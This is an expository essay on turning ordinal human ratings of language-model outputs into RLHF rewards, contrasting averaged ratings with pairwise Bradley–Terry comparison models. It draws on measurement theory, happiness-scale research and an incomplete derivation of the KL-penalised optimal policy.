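# Averaging Ordinal Human Ratings into a Reward Signal, and the Alternative of Pairwise Comparison Models

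## How human judgements of model outputs become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a rule for a good answer, such as explaining something clearly or striking the right tone. Developers ask people to judge a model's answers, condense the judgements into one number per answer, and train the model to produce answers with high numbers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

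*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first take a language model that can already follow a user's request. They then collect human judgements and fit a *reward model* to them. The reward model is a network, usually a language model with one small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the *reward*. In the last step, the language model being trained generates responses to many prompts. This model is called the *policy*, and formally it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reward model scores each response, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody reads most of these responses, so the reward model has to generalise from a limited set of human judgements.

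RLHF is now one stage of training among several. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers use the result as the reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning on such tasks, followed by a separate RLHF stage meant to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction.

### Ratings, comparisons and graded comparisons

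Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?". Response A is a correct two-sentence explanation of how air scatters blue light more than red. Response B is the same explanation followed by a long paragraph on the history of optics.

A *rating* places a single response, judged by itself, in one of several ordered categories. Lambert's sample scale runs from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", with 4 for a response that is correct, clear and useful. A rater might well give a 4 to both of two responses, A and B. A *comparison* records only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, for example that A is better than B. A *graded comparison* also records how much better, using ordered labels such as "slightly better".

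Designers of graded scales choose the number of grades and whether to allow a tie. Anthropic's early work on RLHF used eight grades and no tie, so raters had to favor one response. Writers use "Likert scale" loosely, for both ratings and graded comparisons, and often write "ranking" for a comparison of just two responses.

Ratings and comparisons do not always capture the same information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and graded comparisons of the same pairs of responses. The graded comparison had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse enough that two responses can both be rated 4 without being equally good.

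### Two training losses

Developers fit a reward model by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the judgements. With ratings, the standard choice is squared error against the mean rating:

$$
L_{\text{rating}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\bar m_i\bigr)^2,\qquad \bar m_i=\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}m_{ik}
$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the reward model, and $N$ is the number of rated responses. For prompt $x_i$ and response $y_i$, $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$ is the reward the model assigns. $K_i$ is the number of people who rated the response, $m_{ik}$ is the category number from rater $k$, and $\bar m_i$ is the mean of their ratings. If three raters give a response 2, 5 and 5, the target is 4, and a reward of 3 gives a squared error of $(3-4)^2=1$.

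A developer who trains on the three ratings separately with a squared-error loss gets the same target as one who averages them first. The single prediction with the smallest total squared error for 2, 5 and 5 is their mean, 4.

With comparisons, the usual loss for one pair is

$$
L_{\text{comparison}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
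$$

The rater chose response $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any difference $z$ between their rewards into a number between 0 and 1, which the model uses as the probability that a rater would choose $y_c$. Here $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $e$, about 2.718, is its base. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. When the chosen response is ahead by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; when it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the reward of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

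The first loss uses the category numbers directly, while the second uses only the rater's choice of which response is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$. With the second loss, fitting the model determines the size of the rewards. Developers average this loss over all pairs in the data, but that average doesn't include any category numbers.

### Where averaging enters

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of human ratings, is an example of averaging across raters. About 1,000 raters in the United States, engaged through the contractor Scale AI, saw two responses to each prompt, one after the other. They rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, in five categories numbered 0 to 4. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than 2 on helpfulness. The team kept the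 three sets of ratings that agreed most and took their mean. If even those three differed by more than 2 on helpfulness, the team dropped the item, which removed about a tenth of the samples. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each and excludes roughly half of all the annotations.

Keeping only the three closest ratings can change the mean substantially. In their slides on the dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean of all five is 0.8, and the mean of the closest three is 0. The rule protects the average against a careless rater, but it also removes a careful rater who saw something the others missed. According to the paper, some disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

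Wang and colleagues call the five attributes "ordinal scores", meaning that the numbers stand for ordered categories, to justify their measure of agreement between raters. They use a version of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the difference, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 after clearer instructions and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the final filtering. The squared penalty treats differences between category numbers as distances, which the order of the categories alone doesn't justify. The mean and the squared-error loss make the same assumption.

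Graded comparisons go through similar arithmetic. For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters chose among six grades, which Wang and colleagues coded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favouring the first response and positive numbers the second. (A seventh option marked both responses as too bad to compare.) As in HelpSteer2, the team kept the three closest judgements, took their mean and rounded it to the nearest whole number. Judgements of −1, −1 and 1 therefore average to −0.33 and round to 0, although two of the three raters preferred the first response. The team left pairs with an overall score of 0, which made up 22% of the data, out of training as too uncertain. The spacing between grades also comes from the coding rather than from the raters. The coding puts two units between the two "slightly better" grades but one unit between any other neighbouring grades.

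Averaging enters a second time when developers combine several qualities into one reward. For training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, Wang and colleagues computed

$$
0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}
$$

from the reward model's predictions. They then subtracted the mean of this score over the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by its standard deviation. They had picked the weights because these best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. The weights fix an exchange rate: one category of correctness is worth about 1.23 categories of helpfulness, whether the step is from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 4.

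*Rubrics*, lists of criteria written for a particular task or prompt, are a newer method that raises the same issue. Another language model, acting as judge, checks a response against each criterion, and the developer combines the results. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to sum or average the raw scores, with weights where some criteria matter more. The criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) are yes-or-no checks, so the weights are open to dispute but the spacing between categories is not. Partial credit makes the spacing matter again. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) chooses among 0, 0.5 and 1 for the less clear-cut criteria, which puts partial success exactly halfway between failure and full success. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes starting with the same three values and then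 moving to two to make the rewards easier to tell apart, with the nature of each criterion determining how the middle category was converted.

The third average runs across prompts. The policy's training objective, in its simplest form, is the mean reward over a batch of $B$ prompts:

$$
\hat J(\phi)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} r(x_i,y_i)
$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's weights, $y_i$ is a response that the policy generates for prompt $x_i$, and $r$ is the trained reward model. Many training methods also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting point. If the rewards are mean ratings, a gain from 1 to 2 on one prompt cancels a loss from 5 to 4 on another. A user might not consider these changes equal, since the first could turn a useless answer into a poor one while the second only makes an excellent answer slightly less polished.

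Rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons are not necessarily comparable across prompts. As Wang and colleagues point out, adding the same number to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the logistic loss unchanged, because the number cancels in the difference. A response with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage of ratings that they can be compared across prompts, but this is true only to the extent that raters mean the same thing by a 4 on every prompt.

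### How common each format is

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Lambert describes training on them as common practice, and writes in the teaching slides for *Lecture 8* that "almost everyone" does so and keeps ratings on the side. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise presents the Bradley–Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models, and *CE-RM* (2026) reports that most preference datasets use pairs. These sources agree, though they offer informed impressions of the field rather than counts of training runs.

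According to Lambert, graded comparisons are the most common way to collect human preferences, but developers usually discard the grades before training and keep only which response won. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. For one experiment, Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs by treating the response with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one and discarding ties, which left 7,221 training pairs.

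Ratings have also become more common because many teams now replace human raters with model judges. A judge that scores responses one at a time produces ratings, and developers average these much as they average human ones. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had language models rate responses from 1 to 5 against a rubric and tested several ways of averaging two judges into one reward. In some runs they also averaged within a judge, weighting each category number by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 then contributes a 4, even though it gave that category no probability. They describe rubric rewards as "increasingly used", and by November 2026 *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) listed reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage of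 training.

Some systems compare responses in pairs but base the reward mainly on ratings. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), developers trained a judge model on data that included human ratings and graded comparisons. Given two responses, the judge scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and adds a comparative score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares each with its two neighbours in a circle. A response's basic reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from these two comparisons. The comparative score counts only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. If both responses score 4 and the comparative score is 2, the tie-breaking rule changes their scores to 5.5 and 2.5, three points apart, whereas a 4 and a 3 stay one point apart whatever the comparative score. The developers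 then add a brevity bonus that gives the response with the shortest reasoning in the group half a point more than the one with the longest. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA team compared all pairs of responses instead of only neighbours, but combined the scores in the same way.

An objection to averaging ratings therefore applies directly to reward models fitted to mean ratings, to averaged scores from model judges, and to rubrics with partial credit, but not to the larger group of reward models that developers train on simple comparisons.

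The objection relies on a distinction between types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew in 1946. On an *ordinal scale*, numbers indicate only order. Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 loses no information, because the order is the same. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the differences between numbers are also meaningful. Only the zero point and the size of the unit can be changed without losing information, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

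A mean rating depends on the differences between category numbers, so it needs either an interval scale or an argument that an ordinal scale is good enough for the purpose. The question is whether ratings of model outputs meet either condition, and whether comparing outputs in pairs avoids the problem or only moves it to another part of the pipeline.

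## What the average of an ordinal rating depends on

Stevens proposed his scale types to settle a long argument about whether anyone can measure a sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the question from 1932 to 1940 without agreeing. One of its 19 members held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to that of its stimulus is meaningless until someone defines addition for sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that addition is only one of the relations that numbers can represent. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by what their rules allow.

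### Scale types and permissible statistics

Stevens classifies a scale by its *permissible transformations*, which are the changes users can make to its numbers and still use them for everything they could before.

| Scale | Permissible transformations | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Number of cases, most common category |
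| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

Each type also allows the statistics in the rows above it. Stevens's criterion is that a statistic must be invariant under the transformations the scale type permits. The median item stays the median after any change that preserves order, but an item at the mean stays there only if the change is linear.

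Even converting inches to centimetres changes the value of a mean, so Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965) applied the criterion to statements instead of statistics. Hand (1996) adopts their version in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, where a statement is meaningful for a scale if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true.

Suppose five people rate responses A and B from 1 to 5. All five give A a 3, while three give B a 2 and the other two give it a 5, so B has the higher mean, 3.2 to 3.0. Recoding the five categories as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 keeps their order but raises A's mean to 4.0. B's mean stays at 3.2 because categories 2 and 5 kept their numbers, so A now has the higher mean. If the ratings carry only order, then they don't determine which response has the higher mean.

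A's median is category 3 and B's is category 2, so A's median stays higher under every recoding that keeps the order. But B's median would still be 2 if the two enthusiastic raters had also given it a 2, so the median doesn't reflect their enthusiasm. With an even number of ratings, the usual practice of taking the midpoint between the middle two also makes the median depend on the spacing between categories. Stevens objects to this kind of interpolation for the same reason.

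The reversal depends on two distances. Compared with A, B loses the distance from category 3 to category 2 with three raters and gains the distance from 3 to 5 with two. B has the higher mean only while the first distance is less than two-thirds of the second. With equal spacing, the first is half the second, so B leads. If categories 2 and 5 keep their numbers, A takes the lead once category 3 is assigned a value above 3.2. The spacing of the categories therefore determines how much some raters' dissatisfaction with B offsets others' enthusiasm for it.

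Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, and that means and standard deviations were, strictly speaking, improper for them. Yet he granted averaging them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing it. He added that such means are in error to the extent that the intervals between categories are unequal. His objection is therefore a matter of degree, although later textbooks often presented it as a rule.

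### When no recoding can reverse two means

Some comparisons of means don't depend on the spacing at all. Let $l_k$ be the number that stands for category $k$ out of $K$, and let $F_A(k)$ be the share of A's ratings that fall in category $k$ or lower. Every rating of A is worth at least $l_1$, and each step up from category $k$ to $k+1$ adds $l_{k+1}-l_k$ for the share of ratings above $k$. The mean of A is therefore

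$$
\bar l_A=l_1+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(l_{k+1}-l_k)\bigl(1-F_A(k)\bigr)
$$

and subtracting the same expression for B gives

$$
\bar l_A-\bar l_B=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(l_{k+1}-l_k)\bigl(F_B(k)-F_A(k)\bigr)
$$

The steps $l_{k+1}-l_k$ are positive under any recoding that keeps the order. So if $F_A(k)$ is never larger than $F_B(k)$, and is smaller for at least one $k$, A has the higher mean under every such recoding. Statisticians then say that A *first-order stochastically dominates* B. This means that wherever one draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable categories, the share of ratings above it is at least as large for A as for B, and for some line it is larger.

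The two responses in the example fail this condition:

| Category $k$ | Share of A at $k$ or lower | Share of B at $k$ or lower | $F_B(k)-F_A(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

With equal steps of 1, the last column adds up to −0.2, so B leads by 0.2. The recoding has steps of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which changes the sum to $2\times0.6-0.5\times0.4-0.5\times0.4=0.8$, so A leads by 0.8.

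When the last column contains both signs, some recoding of the categories will always reverse the order of the means. For example, A gets the higher mean if the step from 2 to 3 is widened and the others are narrowed until the positive term outweighs the rest. Hand uses an extreme case of this recoding, which assigns one low value to every category up to some point and one high value to every category above it. If two means keep the same order under all such recodings, one set of ratings must dominate the other.

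Suppose a third response, C, gets ratings of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. It dominates A, since nobody rates it below 3 and three people rate it higher. Its lead over A is 1.0 with the original numbers and 0.5 after the recoding. Dominance determines which response is ahead but not by how much, and the squared-error loss trains a reward model on both. Dominance is also fragile with so few ratings, since C would no longer dominate A if a sixth rater gave C a 2.

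### Objections to Stevens's rule

The best-known objection is a humorous story from 1953 by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, in which a professor sells football players their shirt numbers and the freshmen accuse the professor of selling them unusually low ones. In Velleman and Wilkinson's retelling (*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, 1993), the professor protests that the numbers are only labels. A statistician remarks that "the numbers don't know where they came from", averages them anyway, and tests the accusation.

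Lord's statistician is right that arithmetic works on any numbers, and the test is a legitimate way to check whether the freshmen got low numbers. A developer can likewise check whether raters gave B more points than A, and they did, by 3.2 to 3.0. But asking which response is better is asking about something the points stand for, and the numbers in Lord's story don't stand for anything of that kind. Hand makes the general point that the statistical test is valid, but it tests one particular assignment of numbers, and another assignment that represents the facts equally well may give a different result.

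Velleman and Wilkinson criticise a practice that grew out of Stevens's work. Textbooks printed charts that matched statistical tests to scale types, and some software refused to run an analysis until the user changed the declared type. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that data don't have a fixed type. They give the example of a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets and the winning number was 126. One guest used the number as a label when she checked it against her own ticket. She then used it as a count when she remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people. One of the authors, who held ticket 56, used only the order when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win. All three uses were valid because both people knew how the organisers had handed out the tickets.

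Their other main point, taken from the statistician John Tukey, is that real measurements fall between the scale types. A gauge with small calibration errors that vary along its range doesn't give a perfect interval scale, but treating its readings as mere ranks would discard most of their information. The same could be true of ratings. If a rater's categories really sit at 1, 2, 3.1, 4 and 5, the ordinary mean is slightly wrong but much more informative than the order alone.

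The difference between the types can be gradual, as the *trimmed mean* shows. It drops the same number of ratings from each end before averaging. Without trimming, B leads A by 3.2 to 3.0. Dropping the highest and lowest rating of each response leaves 2, 2 and 5 for B, and the responses tie at 3.0. Dropping two from each end leaves the median, and A leads by 3 to 2. Velleman and Wilkinson point out that a trimmed mean uses the distances between values in the middle but only the order of values at the ends, so it belongs to neither of Stevens's categories.

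They also quote Louis Guttman, a pioneer of attitude measurement, who wrote in 1977 that data analysis requires no permission, only "a loss function to be minimized". Developers do train reward models by minimising a loss, but Guttman's remark leaves open which loss to choose. The mean minimises squared error on the category numbers, and the median minimises absolute error. Neither fact justifies using squared error on these numbers rather than on others.

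Velleman and Wilkinson make a good case against banning statistics in advance. Means of ordinal data have often led to useful findings, and in simulations from the 1960s, significance tests seemed to work much the same on typical data whether a scale was ordinal or interval. But they also advise analysts who have reached a conclusion to check whether it is reasonable to expect the kind of scale it requires. For B's lead over A, that means checking whether the step from 2 to 3 is less than two-thirds of the distance from 3 to 5. Under their argument, a developer can compute the mean without answering this question, but the argument provides no evidence about the answer.

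### What the numbers are supposed to represent

Hand traces much of the dispute to two theories of measurement. In the *representational* theory, numbers model relations that already hold between objects. In the *operational* theory, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, so the numbers don't represent anything that exists independently of the procedure.

Hand's example is a set of ten rocks, ranked by which scratches which and numbered from 1 to 10. A new rock gets the number of the softest rock in the set that can scratch it. A representationalist considers the mean hardness of a sample meaningless, because scratching establishes only an order. An operationalist accepts the mean, because other researchers who use the same ten rocks can reproduce it and predict the average for further samples.

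On the operational view, the rating guidelines, the numbered categories and the pool of raters correspond to the ten rocks. Together they define a quantity, the mean rating under these conditions, which a reward model can learn to predict. A developer who renumbers the categories is using a different instrument and so defines a different quantity. If response A has the higher mean under one team's codes and response B has the higher mean under another's, neither team has made a mistake, and the theory provides no basis for deciding which response to reward.

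Hand quotes the measurement theorist Reinhard Niederée, who complains that such definitions suit bureaucrats who want plausible rules for decisions, but usually beg the question in science. Hand replies that shared conventions are useful to more than bureaucrats, and that an operational measure is valuable if it predicts other things. A team could therefore defend its mean ratings with evidence that they predict, say, which responses users later find helpful, rather than by appealing to the definition.

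Sometimes the use of a measurement determines what to average. Hand describes a trial of two diets for calves. Buyers pay by the kilogram, so the mean weight is the right quantity, even if taking logarithms would make the statistics better behaved. Hand cites a warning attributed to the statistician Frank Yates that farmers "are not being paid by the log(kg)". Ratings of responses have no equivalent unit of payment. A developer could choose codes to reflect consequences, for instance by putting a harmful answer much further below a mediocre one than a mediocre one is below an excellent one. That requires a judgement about values that a developer doesn't make by simply numbering the categories 1 to 5.

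Even a good physical scale can leave the choice of average open. Suppose two cars drive 100 km, one at 20 km/h and the other at 100 km/h, while two others each drive it at 50 km/h. The first pair has the higher mean speed, 60 against 50 km/h, but also the longer mean journey time, 3 hours against 2. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the choice between speed and duration as evidence that an interval scale doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Hand responds that speed and duration are different attributes, and that an analyst who knows which one matters has no difficulty choosing. An analyst who treats both as signs of some third thing can use only the order of the values. The same is true of category numbers if they are merely signs of quality, since their squares would be equally good signs.

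Hand also describes a *classical* theory, in which attributes have real amounts that scientists try to discover, perhaps through a distorting instrument. The claim that rating scales are close enough to linear depends on something like this theory, because a scale can be roughly linear only in relation to an underlying quantity. People who doubt that a text has an amount of quality won't accept the claim.

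If there is such a quantity, it is useful to ask which recodings are realistic. Hand suggests that rating scales probably convey more than order but less than exact intervals, so an analyst might consider only the recodings that seem reasonable. For a clinical trial with the categories none, mild, moderate and severe, he suggests fixing none at 0 and severe at 1, then trying all values for mild and moderate that keep the order. A conclusion is safe if it holds for all the reasonable values. Economists who study happiness have done the most to find out which values are reasonable.

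### The same dispute over happiness surveys

Happiness surveys ask people to choose among a few ordered answers, and researchers compare group averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that such comparisons are impossible without strong assumptions. They treat each answer as an interval on a continuous scale of happiness. The cumulative distributions estimated for two groups from large samples almost always cross, so some order-preserving transformation of the scale reverses the order of the groups' means. Bond and Lang find that several well-known results depend on whether happiness follows a normal distribution or a log-normal one, which stretches the upper end of the scale. One is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that a country's average happiness doesn't rise with its income over the long run.

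Recoding gives everyone in a category the same new number. Bond and Lang's objection goes further because they allow people in the same category to differ in happiness, so two groups could give identical answers and still differ in average happiness.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, derive a test of whether recoding the categories can reverse a variable's effect on the mean. For each category, they estimate how a variable such as income changes the share of answers in that category or below. If all these changes have the same sign, no recoding can reverse the effect. The test extends the dominance condition from two groups to regressions. Recoding can reverse the effect only if the variable raises some parts of the distribution and lowers others, just as B pleases some raters more than A does and others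 less.

Kaiser and Vendrik apply the test to the Easterlin paradox in the United States, using survey answers from 1973 to 2006. As national income grew, the shares of people who called themselves "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell, and the share who were "pretty happy" rose. With the categories coded 1, 2 and 3, mean happiness fell slightly as income rose, but the fall was not statistically significant. Mean happiness instead rises with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik concede that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible, but even the most extreme recoding does not produce a significant increase. Bond and Lang obtained significant reversals, mainly because their method lets happiness vary with income within each category. Kaiser and Vendrik consider this speculative, since the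 survey contains no evidence about differences within a category.

The philosopher Michael Plant argues that the steps are approximately equal because respondents want to be understood. A question about happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't define its categories, so respondents have to guess how others will read the numbers, and equal steps are the obvious convention to settle on. This is a reason people might use a scale linearly, but measurements are still needed to show how closely they do.

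Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, set out to measure it. They express the departure from equal spacing as a number between 0 and 1:

$$
C=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{K-1})}{\sqrt{K-2}\,/\,(K-1)}
$$

$\Delta_k$ is the step from category $k$ to the next, as a fraction of the whole scale, and SD is the standard deviation of the steps. The denominator is the largest possible standard deviation. $C$ is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the entire scale. The recoding 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 has a $C$ of 0.35.

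In April 2026, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them when they answered. The sliders started at random positions to avoid suggesting equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur's preferred estimate of the average $C$ is 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187), based on the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and few people had a $C$ above 0.5.

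People asked directly how they used a scale might describe their use as more regular than it was, so it matters that less direct methods agree. In one such method, people rated their own height or weight from 0 to 10 and then reported the actual measurement. The average measurement in each category shows how far apart the categories are. This gave values of about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. Two other methods gave 0.12. All the estimates reject exact linearity, and most are smaller than the slider estimate.

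Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If any order-preserving recoding is allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. With a $C$ between 0.15 and 0.20, the range they treat as plausible, about 25% can. Most of these coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed. Plausible recodings reverse almost none of the estimates that were significant at the 5% level and that the papers used for their conclusions. However, about 85% of estimates with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under a plausible recoding.

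Results from scales for other attitudes are no more robust to recoding than results for wellbeing. In 16 papers from five leading economics journals, some recoding could reverse 58% of coefficients for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same journals.

The relative sizes of effects change much more easily than their signs. Across the papers that included both unemployment and income, the average ratio of their effects on wellbeing ranged from about −2 to −5 under plausible recodings. In data from 1.2 million Americans, the income needed to offset the effect of unemployment was about $226,000 a year with equal steps, and ranged from $186,000 to $312,000 with a $C$ of up to 0.20. Kaiser and Lepinteur also checked Bond and Lang's concern about differences within categories by asking for life satisfaction on both a discrete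 and a continuous scale. The two versions gave nearly identical regression coefficients.

### What carries over to ratings of text

The mathematics applies to any scale with a fixed number of ordered categories. Kaiser and Lepinteur derive the smallest departure from equal spacing that brings two means level. Provided that the resulting steps all remain positive, it is

$$
C^*=\frac{|\bar m_A-\bar m_B|}{(K-1)\sqrt{(K-2)\,V}}
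$$

where $\bar m_A$ and $\bar m_B$ are the means with equally spaced codes and $V$ is the variance of the differences $F_B(k)-F_A(k)$. For the two responses in the example, $V$ is 0.1675 and $C^*$ is $0.2/(4\sqrt{3\times0.1675})$, or about 0.07. Codes of roughly 1, 2.01, 3.21, 4.10 and 5 are enough to produce a tie. The earlier recoding was far more extreme than it needed to be.

A value of 0.07 is less than half of the average departure that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured. That doesn't make a reversal likely, because $C$ measures the size of a departure but not its direction, and steps that are wider at the top of the scale would increase B's lead. With a $C$ of 0.174, B could be anywhere from 0.69 ahead of A to 0.29 behind. Whether B leads therefore depends on the spacing, which nobody has measured in enough detail for these ratings.

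The slider results are a weaker guide to ratings of text, because they come from people judging their own lives on eleven numbered categories. Raters of text usually have about five categories, often with a written definition for each. From a definition such as "correct, clear and useful", a rater can work out which responses belong in category 4, but not how far category 4 is from category 3. Plant's argument is also weaker here, because a rater who applies written definitions doesn't need to guess at a shared spacing. Kaiser and Vendrik report that departures from linearity seem to be larger on scales with as few as three options, so the shortest rating scales need extra caution. None of this evidence concerns the language models that now often replace human raters.

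The correlation of 0.90 between graded comparisons and rating differences in HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't show that the categories are evenly spaced. The unevenly spaced codes 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 have a correlation of 0.97 with the codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, yet the two sets can rank A and B differently.

The number of ratings also matters. The reassuring results about happiness concern estimates that are large compared with their statistical uncertainty, usually from thousands of survey answers. A developer who finds that one model's responses get higher ratings than another's across thousands of prompts may be in a similar position. But the target for a single response is often the average of only three to five ratings. B's lead over A is only about a quarter of its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. More raters would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't remove the effect of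 unequal steps.

The spacing of the codes is most likely to change a response's rank when raters disagree about it. If nearly everyone finds one response better than another, the ratings will tend to satisfy the dominance condition, and the spacing can change only the size of the lead. If a response delights some people and disappoints others, as B does, wider spacing at the top of the scale favours it, while wider spacing at the bottom favours a response that everyone finds acceptable.

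Many people can rate the same text response, and each person can rate many responses, whereas in a happiness survey only one person can report on a given life. Researchers can therefore estimate the spacing between rating levels and each rater's severity from text ratings, although this requires a statistical model with its own assumptions.

The instability of relative sizes is the finding most directly relevant to rewards. The HelpSteer2 weights set an exchange rate between correctness and helpfulness, much like the one between unemployment and income, and averaging rewards across prompts relies on similar rates. Modest recodings can change the results of both calculations even when every pair of responses keeps its order.

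## Which training steps use the size of a reward

If a developer changes every reward but keeps the responses ranked in the same order, the trained model may or may not change, depending on how the developer uses the rewards.

### Picking the best of several samples

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model generates n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as rewards of 1, 2 and 5. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, whatever the distances between its rewards.

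*Rejection sampling* also fine-tunes the model on the selected responses. Lambert describes selecting either the best response to each prompt, which requires only the order within each prompt, or the responses with the highest rewards in the whole pool, which requires an order across prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the five responses with the highest rewards include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best reward is 0.6. Adding 0.4 to every reward for the fifth prompt would put at least two of its responses in the top five without changing the order within any prompt.

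The order of rewards is enough only after the developer has combined everything into one reward per response. Changing the numbers assigned to the rating categories before averaging, even while keeping their order, can change which response has the highest mean and therefore which one best-of-n selects.

### The optimum under a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of all responses. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a single prompt it is

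$$
J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}
$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the policy from the starting model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

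Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the response with the highest reward, and only the order would matter. To find the best policy with the penalty, define

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}
$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

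$$
J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}
$$

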